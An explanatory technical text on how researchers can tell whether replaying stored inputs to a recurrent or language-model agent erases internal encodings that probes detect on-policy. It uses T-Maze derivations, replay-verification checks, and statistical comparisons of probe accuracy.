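# Diagnosing replay-induced loss of encodings in recorded agent activations

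## What does it mean for a recording to lose an encoding?

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program, usually a neural network, that receives observations from an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated aircraft, and chooses actions in it. At every time step, the network computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. To learn what an agent represents about its surroundings, researchers record its activations and try to predict variables from them, such as where the goal is, what the agent saw fifty steps ago or what it will do next. If the prediction works on new data, the activations contain readable information about the variable, which is called an encoding of it.

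In an on-policy recording, the agent chooses its own actions in a live environment. In a replayed recording, researchers feed the agent stored inputs, and its actions have no effect on them. (The word "replay" also names a way of training networks on stored experience and a kind of brain activity in the hippocampus, but neither is meant here.) Replay needs no running simulator and gives every agent exactly the same inputs. However, an encoding that researchers can decode on-policy may be weaker, absent or unreadable in the replayed recording because of how they made that recording. This is called replay-induced loss, and researchers who have only the replayed recording cannot distinguish it from an agent that never had the encoding.

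### The agent and its memory

The problem arises mainly in partially observable environments, where a single observation does not determine the state of the world. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the standard formal account. The environment has a state s_t. The probability of each next state depends on s_t and the agent's action a_t, and the probability of each observation o_t depends on s_t. The agent never receives s_t. It has only the history of its observations and actions so far, plus the rewards if the designers feed those in as well.

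A history grows with every step, so a recurrent agent compresses it into a hidden state h of fixed size, which it carries from one step to the next:

h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t, a_(t-1))

Here f is the function the network learned in training, which stays fixed afterwards. At the first step there is no previous hidden state or action, so the network starts from a fixed initial value, often zeros. At each step, the agent picks a_t based on h_t. Any information it has at step t about earlier observations must come through h_(t-1), unless the last action or the outside world carries some trace of that information.

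### Probes and decoding accuracy

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from recorded activations. It is usually linear, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of the activations. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses both a linear regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The neural network can find encodings that the linear regression misses, but it can also do some of the computing itself, which makes it harder to tell what the agent had already computed.

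Researchers have to test the probe on episodes they did not train it on. Neighbouring steps of an episode are so similar that the probe could otherwise score well by recognising the episode. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of agents that steer uncrewed aircraft, fitted its reference probes on runs from 250 random seeds and scored them on runs from 250 others.

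Decoding accuracy is the share of test cases in which the probe gives the right answer. The number means little without a baseline. In *Chameleon* (2026), which concerns robot manipulation with memory, chance was 1/3 on a shell game and 1/27 on a task of adding seasonings, so an accuracy of 40% would be unimpressive on one and remarkable on the other. Where some answers are more common than others, the fair baseline is a probe that always gives the most frequent one. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) expresses accuracy as a fraction of the room above that baseline:

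recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent class. To invent an example: if the goal is on the left in 60% of episodes and the probe is right in 80%, recovery is 0.2/0.4, or one half. For a continuous quantity such as a distance, the aircraft study first rescales the variable to unit variance and then reports 1 − RMSE², where RMSE is the probe's typical error. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0.

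In a second comparison, *Chameleon* runs the same kind of probe on the current observation and on the memory state, at moments when the observation alone cannot determine the right action. If the probe does as well on the observation as on the memory state, the result provides no evidence about memory. Even a good score on the memory state shows only that a probe can recover the variable, not that the agent uses it.

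### The T-Maze

The simplest task that needs memory is probably the T-Maze, which Bakker introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). An agent starts in a long corridor that leads to a junction. A "road sign" at the start shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction. Every observation in the corridor is the same, and the junction looks the same in both versions of the maze, so the agent has to remember one bit for the whole walk. Bakker's agents, which used a recurrent network with gated memory cells, managed this in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 steps.

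Lambrechts and colleagues formalized the task, and the running example is their version with a corridor of length 50. At step 0 the agent observes either Up or Down, with equal probability. If it walks straight ahead, it observes Corridor at steps 1 to 49 and Junction at step 50. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, and the wrong turn gives a reward of −0.1.

The agent walks to the right in the corridor whatever the cue was, but it must remember the cue the whole way to turn correctly at the junction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show why by derivation in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*. They separate the information that the current action requires from the information that memory must hold because no later observation will restore it before the agent needs it. At every step in the corridor, the first quantity is zero and the second is one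 bit. So if a probe fails to find the cue in mid-corridor, the failure can't be explained by saying that a good agent doesn't need to represent the cue until the junction.

Lambrechts and colleagues found information about the maze's state in the hidden states of agents that had learned the 50-step T-Maze. *ALER* (2026) reports decoding the initial cue from the hidden state with a score of 0.98 to 1.00 in T-Mazes with extra rules.

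### Kinds of recording

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of an on-policy recording. The researchers ran a trained agent for 1,000 episodes on levels of a box-pushing puzzle and tested their probes on the agent's memory during those episodes. The recording is on-policy because the agent's own choices produced everything in the test set.

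Different kinds of replay carry very different risks. The least risky is to feed an agent the full history of one of its own earlier runs, from the first step. (Any replay of an agent's own run is self-replay.) Researchers did this with a language-model agent in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). They had the model's weights and the exact text tokens of each run. They cut the runs after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns, passed each shortened run through the model from its beginning and recorded the activations at the last token. In a recurrent agent, the update equation implies that the same inputs from the same initial state give the same hidden states at every step, provided the replay matches the original run in every respect.

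Researchers may instead replay only a fragment of the agent's own run, starting in the middle, because the log is incomplete or the episodes are too long to process whole. The agent's hidden state at that point is usually missing, so the researchers start from a blank one. Training recurrent agents on stored experience raises a related concern about the initial hidden states, which Kapturowski et al. studied as "recurrent state staleness" in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*.

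The stored trajectory may also come from another agent, a human player, or an experimenter who wrote the inputs by hand. The probing in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* used episodes from a random policy and from an expert one. Such recordings do not always lose the encoding researchers want. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers fed existing behaviour data through a frozen sequence model and trained linear probes to predict the hidden subgoal behind the behaviour. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the layers. The probes therefore measured an encoding that survives replay, or at least forms under it. Without an on-policy recording of the same model, nobody can tell whether that encoding would otherwise have been stronger.

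### A fragment that loses the cue

The T-Maze shows how complete the loss can be. The following is a derivation, not an experiment.

Suppose we record an agent that solves the 50-step maze every time, cut each run at step 25, and replay the second half from a blank hidden state. The inputs are the observation Corridor and the past action Right at steps 25 to 49, then Junction and Right at step 50. Both these inputs and the blank starting state are identical in the Up maze and the Down maze. Since f is a fixed function, the hidden state at step 25 is the same in both mazes, and so is the hidden state at every later step up to the junction.

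A probe that receives the same activations in both mazes has to give the same answer in both, so it is right half the time when the two cues are equally common. This is true of both linear probes and neural networks, regardless of the number of episodes, and would also be true with a longer corridor. Discarding the first few replayed steps to let the hidden state settle does not help, because it settles to the same values in both mazes.

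The agent needs the cue to act well. If it had to act at the junction from the replayed hidden state, it would have the same preference in both mazes, and its average reward would be (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95. On-policy it earns 4 every time. The agent had the cue at step 25, but the researchers erased it when they blanked the state. Restoring the state would bring the cue back.

The derivation assumes that the stored actions do not depend on the cue. If the agent tended to bump into the upper wall in Up mazes and the lower wall in Down mazes, the past actions would carry the cue into the replay. The cue also leaks if the fragment runs one step past the junction, because the stored turn is then an input. A probe on that last step will decode the cue even from an agent that has no memory of it.

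### Why fixed inputs can weaken an encoding

Replay can also disrupt an encoding without blanking the hidden state, because the recorded inputs may not fit the agent's memory. In a live environment, the hidden state shapes the action, the action shapes the next observation, and that observation updates the hidden state, so the inputs fit the memory that receives them. Under replay, the stored past action may differ from the one the agent would have chosen, the observation that would have refreshed a fading memory may never arrive, and nothing the agent does can correct the mismatch. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of mismatch in artificial agents. They took a cycle of observations from an agent's own run and played it repeatedly to the same network from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of these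 settled into stable cycles, but in most of the cycles, which the researchers call "ghost orbits", the network's actions did not match the recorded ones. This result is about actions and does not show that any particular encoding was lost.

### Four explanations of a failed probe

If a researcher looks for the cue in a replayed recording and the probe scores 50%, any of four things could have happened.

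The agent may never encode the variable, in which case a probe on an on-policy recording should also fail, however much data the researcher collects. In the T-Maze, behaviour offers an independent check, since an agent without the cue cannot turn correctly more than half the time. This check is unavailable for a variable that no action depends on. Even when behaviour is good, the information may be stored somewhere other than the recorded activations. In one of their own tasks, which requires two bits of memory, Li, Xu and colleagues read only 1.06 bits from a quantised readout of a recurrent network. The network's unmeasured state also carried history. They also point out that a robot can store a cue in its own pose. "Never encodes" should therefore mean "never encodes in the recorded activations".

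The encoding may exist on-policy but fail to form under replay. In the extreme case, the mid-corridor fragment, a probe should succeed on the on-policy recording, but no probe of any type should succeed on the replayed one, wherever the researcher trained it. In a milder case, a probe would score above chance on the replayed recording but lower than on the on-policy one.

The encoding may also form under replay but in different coordinates. In an invented example, one unit of the network is active after an Up cue on-policy, and a different unit does the same job under replay. A probe that learned to read the original unit will fail on the replayed recording even though the cue is encoded there. A new linear probe would find it. If the code has changed in a more complicated way, even a new linear probe may miss it, and the researcher would need a more flexible one. In either case, a probe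 trained on the on-policy recording should score well on that recording. The same ambiguity arose in the aircraft study, where somebody else temporarily overrode the agents' control. A poor score could mean that the memory had degraded or only that the reference probe no longer suited the hidden states, so the researchers also scored each condition with a probe fitted to that condition. Their experiment involved interruptions, not replay, so it supports the distinction but does not show how often replay changes an encoding's coordinates.

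The last possibility is that the test is too weak to detect an encoding that is intact. Say a probe has a true accuracy of 70% and the researcher has 20 test episodes. She requires at least 15 right answers, because guessing would score that high only about 2% of the time. The probe will fall short in about 58% of such experiments. An on-policy recording of the same size would have the same problem.

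Too little variation in the variable is a more serious form of the same weakness. If every stored trajectory comes from an Up maze, a probe that always answers "Up" is right 100% of the time, and recovery is zero divided by zero. An on-policy recording with both cues would then succeed, just as it would after a real loss. On-policy recordings have a similar problem, because an agent's behaviour determines which states it visits. *When Does Reward Teach State?* trained a separate probe on random play for that reason. The choice of episodes can change a score substantially. In one of the mazes in *ALER*, probes for the required turn scored 0.70 on the hidden state over all episodes and 0.87 when fitted and tested on successful episodes only.

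A null result on replay alone cannot separate the four explanations, because all of them are compatible with the same 50%. Collecting more of the same replayed data helps only if the test had too little data. An on-policy recording narrows the possibilities. If the probe fails there too, either the agent does not encode the variable in those activations or the test is too weak. If the probe succeeds, the agent does encode the variable, and the researcher still has to find out whether the encoding failed to form under replay, changed its coordinates, or was present but undetectable because the trajectories varied too little.

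## Did the replay give the agent the same inputs and starting state?

A researcher should check that the replay software works before blaming a failed probe on the agent or on the nature of replay. The easiest test is to run self-replay from the first step of an episode and compare the live and replayed hidden states. If they match, any probe will give the same answers on both recordings. If they differ, the recording procedure has a fault, and the step where they first differ helps to identify it.

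### Why the hidden states have to match

Let x_t stand for everything the network receives at step t: the observation, the past action and, in some agents, the last reward, a reset signal or random noise. The update equation becomes

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

A prime marks the replayed version of each quantity. Suppose the replay uses the same weights, so that f is the same function, starts from the same state and feeds in the same inputs. At step 0,

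h'_0 = f(h'_(-1), x'_0) = f(h_(-1), x_0) = h_0

If the states agree at step t − 1, then at step t

h'_t = f(h'_(t-1), x'_t) = f(h_(t-1), x_t) = h_t

By induction, agreement at step 0 therefore gives agreement at every later step of the episode. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (*Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, 2023) use the same property when they write a recurrent agent's hidden state as a function of its past observations and actions.

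The environment and the agent's choice of action can both be random, because the replay feeds in the actions the agent originally chose. Only the update has to give the same output for the same inputs.

If the replayed hidden states differ from the recorded ones by more than rounding error, the replay must have changed the weights, the starting state or an input. Matching states are weaker evidence that every input was right, because a wrong input may not affect the hidden states, or the replay may have zeroed an input that was already zero. In the T-Maze, for example, an agent that walks straight gets no reward until it turns, so a replay that set every reward to zero would still match the recording along the whole corridor.

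### Inputs that go missing

Stored observations are often only part of what the agent received. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) describes recurrent agents that also received their last action and last reward as inputs. In Mortar Mayhem, a grid game in which the agent memorises a series of moves and then carries them out, the input vector had 490 numbers for the grid, 4 for the last action and 1 for the last reward. A log of observations alone would lack the five action and reward numbers. If the replay software filled those positions with zeros, the agent would receive a pattern that no action produces, since a real action appears as a single 1 among zeros.

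An invented example shows what this can do to a probe. Suppose the T-Maze agent's memory is a single number with the update

h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + o_t + a_(t-1)

where o is +1 for Up, −1 for Down and 0 in the corridor, and a is 1 after a move to the right and 0 at the start. On-policy, h at step 2 is 1.75 in the Up maze and 1.25 in the Down maze, so a probe learns to answer "Up" above 1.5. If the replay leaves out the actions, the values become 0.25 and −0.25. The cue still separates them by 0.5, but both lie below 1.5, and the probe answers "Down" every time.

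A log that includes actions and rewards may still hold the wrong version of them. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes a standard PPO program for continuous control that clips each action to the valid range before sending it to the environment, but stores the unclipped action. The program also rescales and clips rewards. The replay has to feed in whichever version the network received during the original run.

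The same program normalises observations with a running mean and variance, which change as new observations arrive. If a raw reading of 12 arrives when the mean is 10 and the divisor is 2, the network receives 1. If the mean has moved to 11 by the time of the replay, the same reading becomes 0.5. Storing the normalised observation is safest. Agents that play video games often receive a stack of the last few frames. If the log holds only one frame per step, the replay has to rebuild the stack, including any padding at the start of the episode.

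A replay can fail to reset the agent's memory between episodes, or accidentally reset it in the middle of one. PPO programs use an end-of-episode flag to reset the hidden state to zeros. If a researcher joins several episodes into one log and loses the flags, the agent enters the second maze with its memory of the first. Pleines and colleagues found that their software library silently started from zeros when their program passed an empty value as the hidden state. If a replay with this bug processed a long episode in pieces, it would erase the memory at every join, which is how the T-Maze fragment lost its cue.

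The network may also differ between the two recordings. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, has to be off in both recordings, unless the researcher saved the random choices and can repeat them. The replay must use the weights from the checkpoint that produced the live run, because an agent's weights change with each training update.

### Running the check

The procedure needs either a log that begins at the start of the episode or a saved hidden state. Otherwise, the replay would have to begin from a blank or burned-in hidden state, which would break the proof's assumption. The procedure doesn't need a snapshot of the environment.

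1. During the live run, save the raw observations, actions, rewards and reset flags, the exact numbers that entered the network, and the hidden state at every step, including the initial one. Save the weights and random seeds too.
2. Load those weights, restore the initial hidden state, and feed in the exact numbers from the live run. This tests the network without the preprocessing.
3. Repeat the replay from the raw log, using the software intended for the real study. If only this replay fails, the preprocessing is at fault.
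4. For each replay, plot d_t = ‖h'_t − h_t‖ / ‖h_t‖ against t. This is the size of the difference as a fraction of the size of the live hidden state. A logarithmic scale makes small early differences visible.

The test episodes should include resets and nonzero rewards, or faults in those inputs will go unnoticed.

PPO programs already use a related check. They save the hidden state before collecting data, rebuild the later states during training, and divide each action's new probability by its old one. The ICLR Blog Track guide recommends checking that this ratio is exactly 1 before the first weight update, because any other value means the program failed to reconstruct the original probabilities. However, a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right hidden state, so the replay check compares hidden states directly. For example, a T-Maze agent walks right in the corridor whatever the cue was,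 so the ratio could stay at 1 even if the replay had erased the cue.

At the first step where the states differ, the previous states still agreed, so the step itself is a clue to the fault.

| Where the difference begins | Likely fault | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Wrong checkpoint, wrong starting state, wrongly processed observation, or active dropout | Replay twice. If the two replays differ from each other, look for dropout or other noise. |
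| Step 1, after the first action | Last action missing, in the wrong version, or taken from the wrong step | Compare the logged action with the network's actual input. |
| The step after the first nonzero reward | Reward missing or wrongly scaled | Replay an episode without rewards. |
| The first step after a reset, or at a join between pieces | Lost reset flag, or a memory blanked by accident | Print the hidden state on both sides of the boundary. |
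| No clear onset, but slow growth from almost zero | Rounding error, or normalisation that kept updating in only one of the recordings | Repeat both recordings at higher numerical precision. Rounding error should shrink. |

These interpretations follow from the update equation, not from faults observed in real studies. An early fault can hide a later one, so the researcher should rerun the check after each repair.

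### Language-model agents

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the activations at each token depend on that token and all the earlier ones in the context, not on a recurrent hidden state. The log therefore has to contain the full context, including the instructions, the agent's own output and the results of any tools it used. Cutting off the beginning can erase information, just as clearing a recurrent agent's memory does.

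The log should contain the token IDs as well as the text. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting output tokens to text and back can change the token sequence.

The researcher also has to feed in the stored tokens rather than let the model generate its answer again. Thinking Machines asked a large language model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After such a split the inputs differ, so comparing activations no longer tests the replay.

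The cause is rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying order to how parallel threads are scheduled. Thinking Machines disputes this and argues that the main cause is the varying number of requests that a server processes together. When Thinking Machines used GPU routines that keep the order fixed regardless of that number, all 1,000 answers were identical. This suggests that researchers can eliminate much of the numerical difference.

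Higher-precision arithmetic also helps. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points with 16-bit BF16 arithmetic and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

Self-replay of a transformer usually changes the order of additions, because the live model produces one token at a time and the replay processes the whole text at once. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, measured the effect on the last hidden layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the 2,048th generated token in 2,000 responses. By their counts, about 8.5% of all values had a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, but only about 0.5% of the 128 largest values in each response did. Most of the mismatched exponents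 differed by one, which a tiny change can cause if a value lies near a power of two. Rounding errors among the largest values also grew moderately with position in the text, which is the slow growth in the last row of the table.

Differences between software packages can be larger. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the software that generates text during training with the software that updates the weights. Given the same weights and tokens, the two usually assigned nearly the same probability to a token, but the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Using the same model code and fixed-order routines in both eliminated the gap.

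Averages can conceal such outliers, so the researcher should plot every token. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a mean log-probability difference of only 0.0008 per token for a standard set-up, but positive and negative differences partly cancel in that mean. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, are especially vulnerable. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a small numerical change can send a token to different sub-networks.

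An outdated checkpoint can look like a software difference. Li and colleagues separate the two with a third calculation. Let q be the probability that the live software gave a token, p_new the probability from the replay software with newer weights, and p_old the probability from the replay software with the live run's weights. Then

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

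The first bracket measures the change in weights and the second the numerical difference. The same subtraction works for activations.

### How much difference is acceptable?

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) set their threshold by running the same models on different GPUs and software and treating the resulting spread as the normal range. Comparing activations over two tokens was enough to detect that a model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits. But for one mixture-of-experts model, switching between two common software packages changed the token scores about as much as compressing the model's stored context to 8 bits, so they excluded the variation from that switch from the normal range in their main analysis. A researcher replaying an agent has to make a similar judgement about which differences to tolerate.

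These experiments measured tokens, probabilities and activations, but not whether a probe lost an encoding. For a linear probe with a yes-or-no answer, the researcher can calculate a limit on how much the score changes. The probe computes w·h + b and answers according to the sign. If replay changes h by δ, the score changes by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in magnitude. Any on-policy score further from zero than that keeps its sign. If nearly all the scores are that far from zero, rounding error can't explain why the probe succeeds on-policy and fails under replay.

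Passing self-replay validates the recording software only on inputs that the agent produced. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar limit in which somebody could run arbitrary text through a model and get perfectly matching activations, even though the model never generated that text. Suppose a researcher feeds the T-Maze agent a human player's log that wanders back and forth in the corridor. The software may compute every hidden state correctly, but an agent that always walks straight has no on-policy run with that history, so self-replay can't show whether the cue is still readable from those states.

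## Is the feature harder to decode from the replayed recording?

Once the replay software works, a researcher can replay the logs she cares about, such as the human player's, and test whether the feature is harder to decode from them. The basic comparison needs two probes. She trains one on on-policy episodes and tests it on other on-policy episodes, then trains the other on replayed episodes and tests it on other replayed episodes. Each probe can learn the code in its own recording, so a simple change of coordinates doesn't count as a loss. (Whether a probe trained in one condition works in the other is a separate question.)

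A lower score on the replayed recording may mean that the encoding is weaker there, or that the two tests were not equally hard.

### Giving both probes the same chance

Both probes should be of the same type and train on the same number of episodes, with the same number of moments from each. Too little training data can make a probe much less accurate. The agents in Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, had 512 recurrent units, so a linear probe with one output had 513 adjustable numbers. Trained on one moment from each of 200 episodes, such a probe could fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones, and then fail on new episodes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit this problem. The best penalty strength may differ between recordings, so the researcher should choose it by the same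 procedure for each, using only the training episodes.

The split between training and test data matters too. The agents in that study searched for food and avoided predators in arenas newly generated for each episode. The researchers trained their position probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%, so that the similarity between neighbouring steps wouldn't help the probes much. This is reasonable for position, which keeps changing, but not for the T-Maze cue. The cue stays the same throughout an episode, so a probe could score well just by recognising the episode. The beginning and end of an episode may also differ. These agents, for example, explored first and later returned to food patches they had found. Assigning each whole episode to either the training or the test set avoids both problems.

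If the replayed recording consists of fragments of the agent's own runs, the researcher can use the same steps of the same episodes in both conditions, with the same episodes assigned to training and testing. The variable then has exactly the same values in the two recordings.

### Counting episodes, not steps

Suppose a probe for the cue is right 75% of the time on 100 test episodes of 50 steps each. A probe that misreads the cue at step 20 will usually misread it at step 21, so the steps are not independent. Treating all 5,000 as independent gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 5,000), or 0.6 percentage points, which is too small. In the extreme case, the probe is right or wrong for whole episodes at a time, so the researcher has only 100 independent results and the standard error is 4.3 points. A 3-point gap between the two recordings would look decisive with the first standard error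 but could easily be chance with the second.

To get realistic error bars, she can average the score within each episode, then repeatedly draw whole episodes at random with replacement and recompute the gap between the recordings. If the same episodes appear in both recordings, she should draw each episode's two scores together.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem because brain activity and behaviour both drift slowly. The Transmitter describes a satirical 2021 study in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* warns that even an animal's location can change slowly enough to produce false correlations with neural activity.

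One remedy is to swap whole sessions. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* measured how well neural activity matched behaviour from the same session, then reassigned the behaviour among sessions 1,000 times and measured the match again. A real relationship should be stronger in the original pairing. With agents, the researcher would swap whole episodes of equal length.

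For the T-Maze cue, she can shuffle the labels among episodes and refit the probe, because the environment chooses the cue at random. Variables that depend on behaviour need more care. Harris and Miller (2023) explain in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* that simple randomisation isn't possible when a subject's earlier actions influence what it is shown later. They propose conditional randomisation, which redraws the experimenter's random choices while taking those earlier actions into account. The same problem arises in any on-policy recording where the agent's actions determine what it observes next.

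### When the variable covers a narrower range

An unchanged encoding can score lower if the variable varies less in the replayed recording. The usual score for a continuous variable is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error variance to the variable's variance.

In an invented example, an agent's hidden state holds an estimate of its distance from a goal. The floor is slippery, so the true distance differs from the estimate by random errors with a variance of 1. A probe can read the estimate perfectly but can't predict the slips. In the on-policy recording the true distance has a variance of 4, so

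R² = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

The stored trajectories stay within a narrower band of distances, with a variance of 1.5, so

R² = 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33

The agent's estimate is equally good in both recordings, but R² has fallen by more than half.

Comparing the error variances directly would give the right answer here, since both are 1. But it can fail if the noise is in the hidden state. Suppose a unit's activation equals the distance plus noise with a variance of 4/3. The best linear probe then shrinks its predictions towards the average distance, and shrinks them more when the distances vary less. On-policy, R² is again 0.75 and the error variance is again 1. In the replayed recording, R² falls to 0.53, while the error variance improves to 0.71. The encoding is the same in both cases, but it looks worse by R² and better by error variance.

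### Matching the recordings

It is safer to compare the two recordings over the same values of the variable. The researcher can divide the variable into bins and draw equal numbers of moments from each bin in both recordings, or keep all the data and give some moments more weight. Either way, she should match the training data as well as the test data, because a probe adapts to the range it trains on.

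Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a weighting method for a related problem. They had a model that predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They wanted to know how much of the drop came from differences in the population and how much from a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. Their method compares performance only on cases that are reasonably common in both places. If p(z) and q(z) are the shares of cases with value z in the two places, the shared distribution is

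s(z) ∝ p(z)q(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

Here z can be any property of a case, including the variable the model predicts. Cai and colleagues studied one model on two populations, but the same calculation works with a separate probe for each recording.

In the next example, also invented, the probes decode a cue in mazes of different lengths. The agent usually finishes within 30 steps, but the human player whose log the researcher replays often takes longer.

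| Steps since the cue | Share of on-policy moments | Share of replayed moments | On-policy accuracy | Replayed accuracy | Shared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 60% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 43% |
| 11–30 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 31–50 | 0% | 40% | none | 60% | 0% |

Overall accuracy is 86% on-policy and 74% under replay, but both probes score 84% on the shared distribution. The method of Cai and colleagues attributes none of the 12-point gap to a difference on comparable moments. It attributes about 1.7 points to the shared moments being slightly harder than the average on-policy moment, and the other 10.3 to the replayed recording's many late moments, which are harder still.

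To match on several quantities at once, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which data set each case came from. With equal numbers of moments from the two recordings, the formula reduces to weighting each moment by the classifier's probability that it came from the other recording. A moment therefore gets almost no weight if the classifier confidently assigns it to the correct recording.

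The classifier should receive quantities such as the decoded variable or the step number, but not the hidden states. If replay moved the hidden states into a new region and destroyed an encoding there, matching on hidden states would discard the moments that show the damage.

Weighting can't help where the recordings don't overlap. In the table, accuracy after step 30 is only 60%, but there are no on-policy moments to compare it with. The agent may always forget the cue by then, or the replay may have weakened its encoding of the cue. The researcher can look for stored trajectories closer to the agent's own behaviour, or run the agent in longer mazes. If neither is possible, she should limit her conclusion to the first 30 steps and not extrapolate from the earlier bins.

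### When on-policy accuracy is too high

A gap can also appear because the on-policy score was misleadingly high. An agent that walks straight through the T-Maze is always at position 25 on step 25, so a probe can decode its position perfectly even if its hidden state encodes only the step number. In the log of a human player who wanders back and forth, the step number no longer determines the position, and the probe's score falls. The agent never encoded its position separately from elapsed time, so replay did not cause it to lose that encoding.

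A quick check is to train a probe on the suspected shortcuts alone. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* does something similar for participants' sex and recruitment site, which could have distorted its result. It tests whether sex and site predict alcohol misuse, and whether brain scans predict sex and site. For an agent, the equivalent is to predict position from the step number and last action. If this works as well as predicting it from the hidden state, the on-policy score is no evidence of a separate encoding of position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a baseline based on the agent's average displacement. Their probes beat it for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future.

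A stricter test compares moments that share the same step number. Suppose position has a total variance of 200 on-policy, with 196 from elapsed time and 4 from differences between episodes at the same step. A probe that uses only a step counter has an error variance of 4, so its overall R² is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. Among moments from the same step, its R² is 1 − 4/4 = 0. If the human log has the same total variance but half of it lies within steps, the step-counting probe's overall R² falls to 0.50. This apparent loss is entirely due to the difference in behaviour, and the within-step R² is zero in both recordings. If the on-policy probe did better within steps when position had the same range in both recordings, that would be much stronger evidence of a loss.

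The same approach works for other shortcuts. The researcher separates a variable from the last action by comparing moments that follow the same action, and separates the cue from position by comparing Up and Down episodes in the same cell. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes a similar control in human brain scans, in which the team repeated their decoding of people's decisions on 100 random subsets of trials, each balanced for response direction and task rule.

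This test works only if the agent's position at a given step varies between episodes. If the agent always walks straight, no analysis of the recording can separate position from elapsed time. Lambrechts and colleagues also trained agents in a stochastic T-Maze, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. On-policy episodes from such a maze would provide this variation.

Matching can also hide a genuine encoding. If an agent always turns correctly at the junction, every moment that follows an upward turn comes from an Up maze, so a decoder can't compare Up mazes with any others among those moments. The researcher should match on the last action only at moments before the agent acts on the cue.

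Discarding data can introduce bias. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, decoded gender from brain scans while trying to remove the effect of brain size, which is larger on average in men. When they selected a subset in which size no longer differed between men and women, accuracy was too high. Using simulations, they found that this happened because the selection tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. They also tried subtracting the part of each brain measurement that could be predicted from brain size. Doing this once for the whole data set made accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance, but doing it separately within each round of cross-validation removed the bias. For agents, this means estimating the correction from the training episodes and applying it unchanged to the test episodes.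 A linear correction may still leave a nonlinear trace of the shortcut that a flexible probe can use.

### What happened when agents acted at random

Lambrechts and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial agents that comes close to this comparison. They used Q-learning to train five kinds of recurrent network, with four training runs for each. In Q-learning, a network learns to estimate the future reward from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers measured how much the hidden state revealed about the belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment given the history so far.

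They measured mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To estimate it, they trained another network to score true pairs of hidden state and belief higher than shuffled pairs. In principle, this method gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

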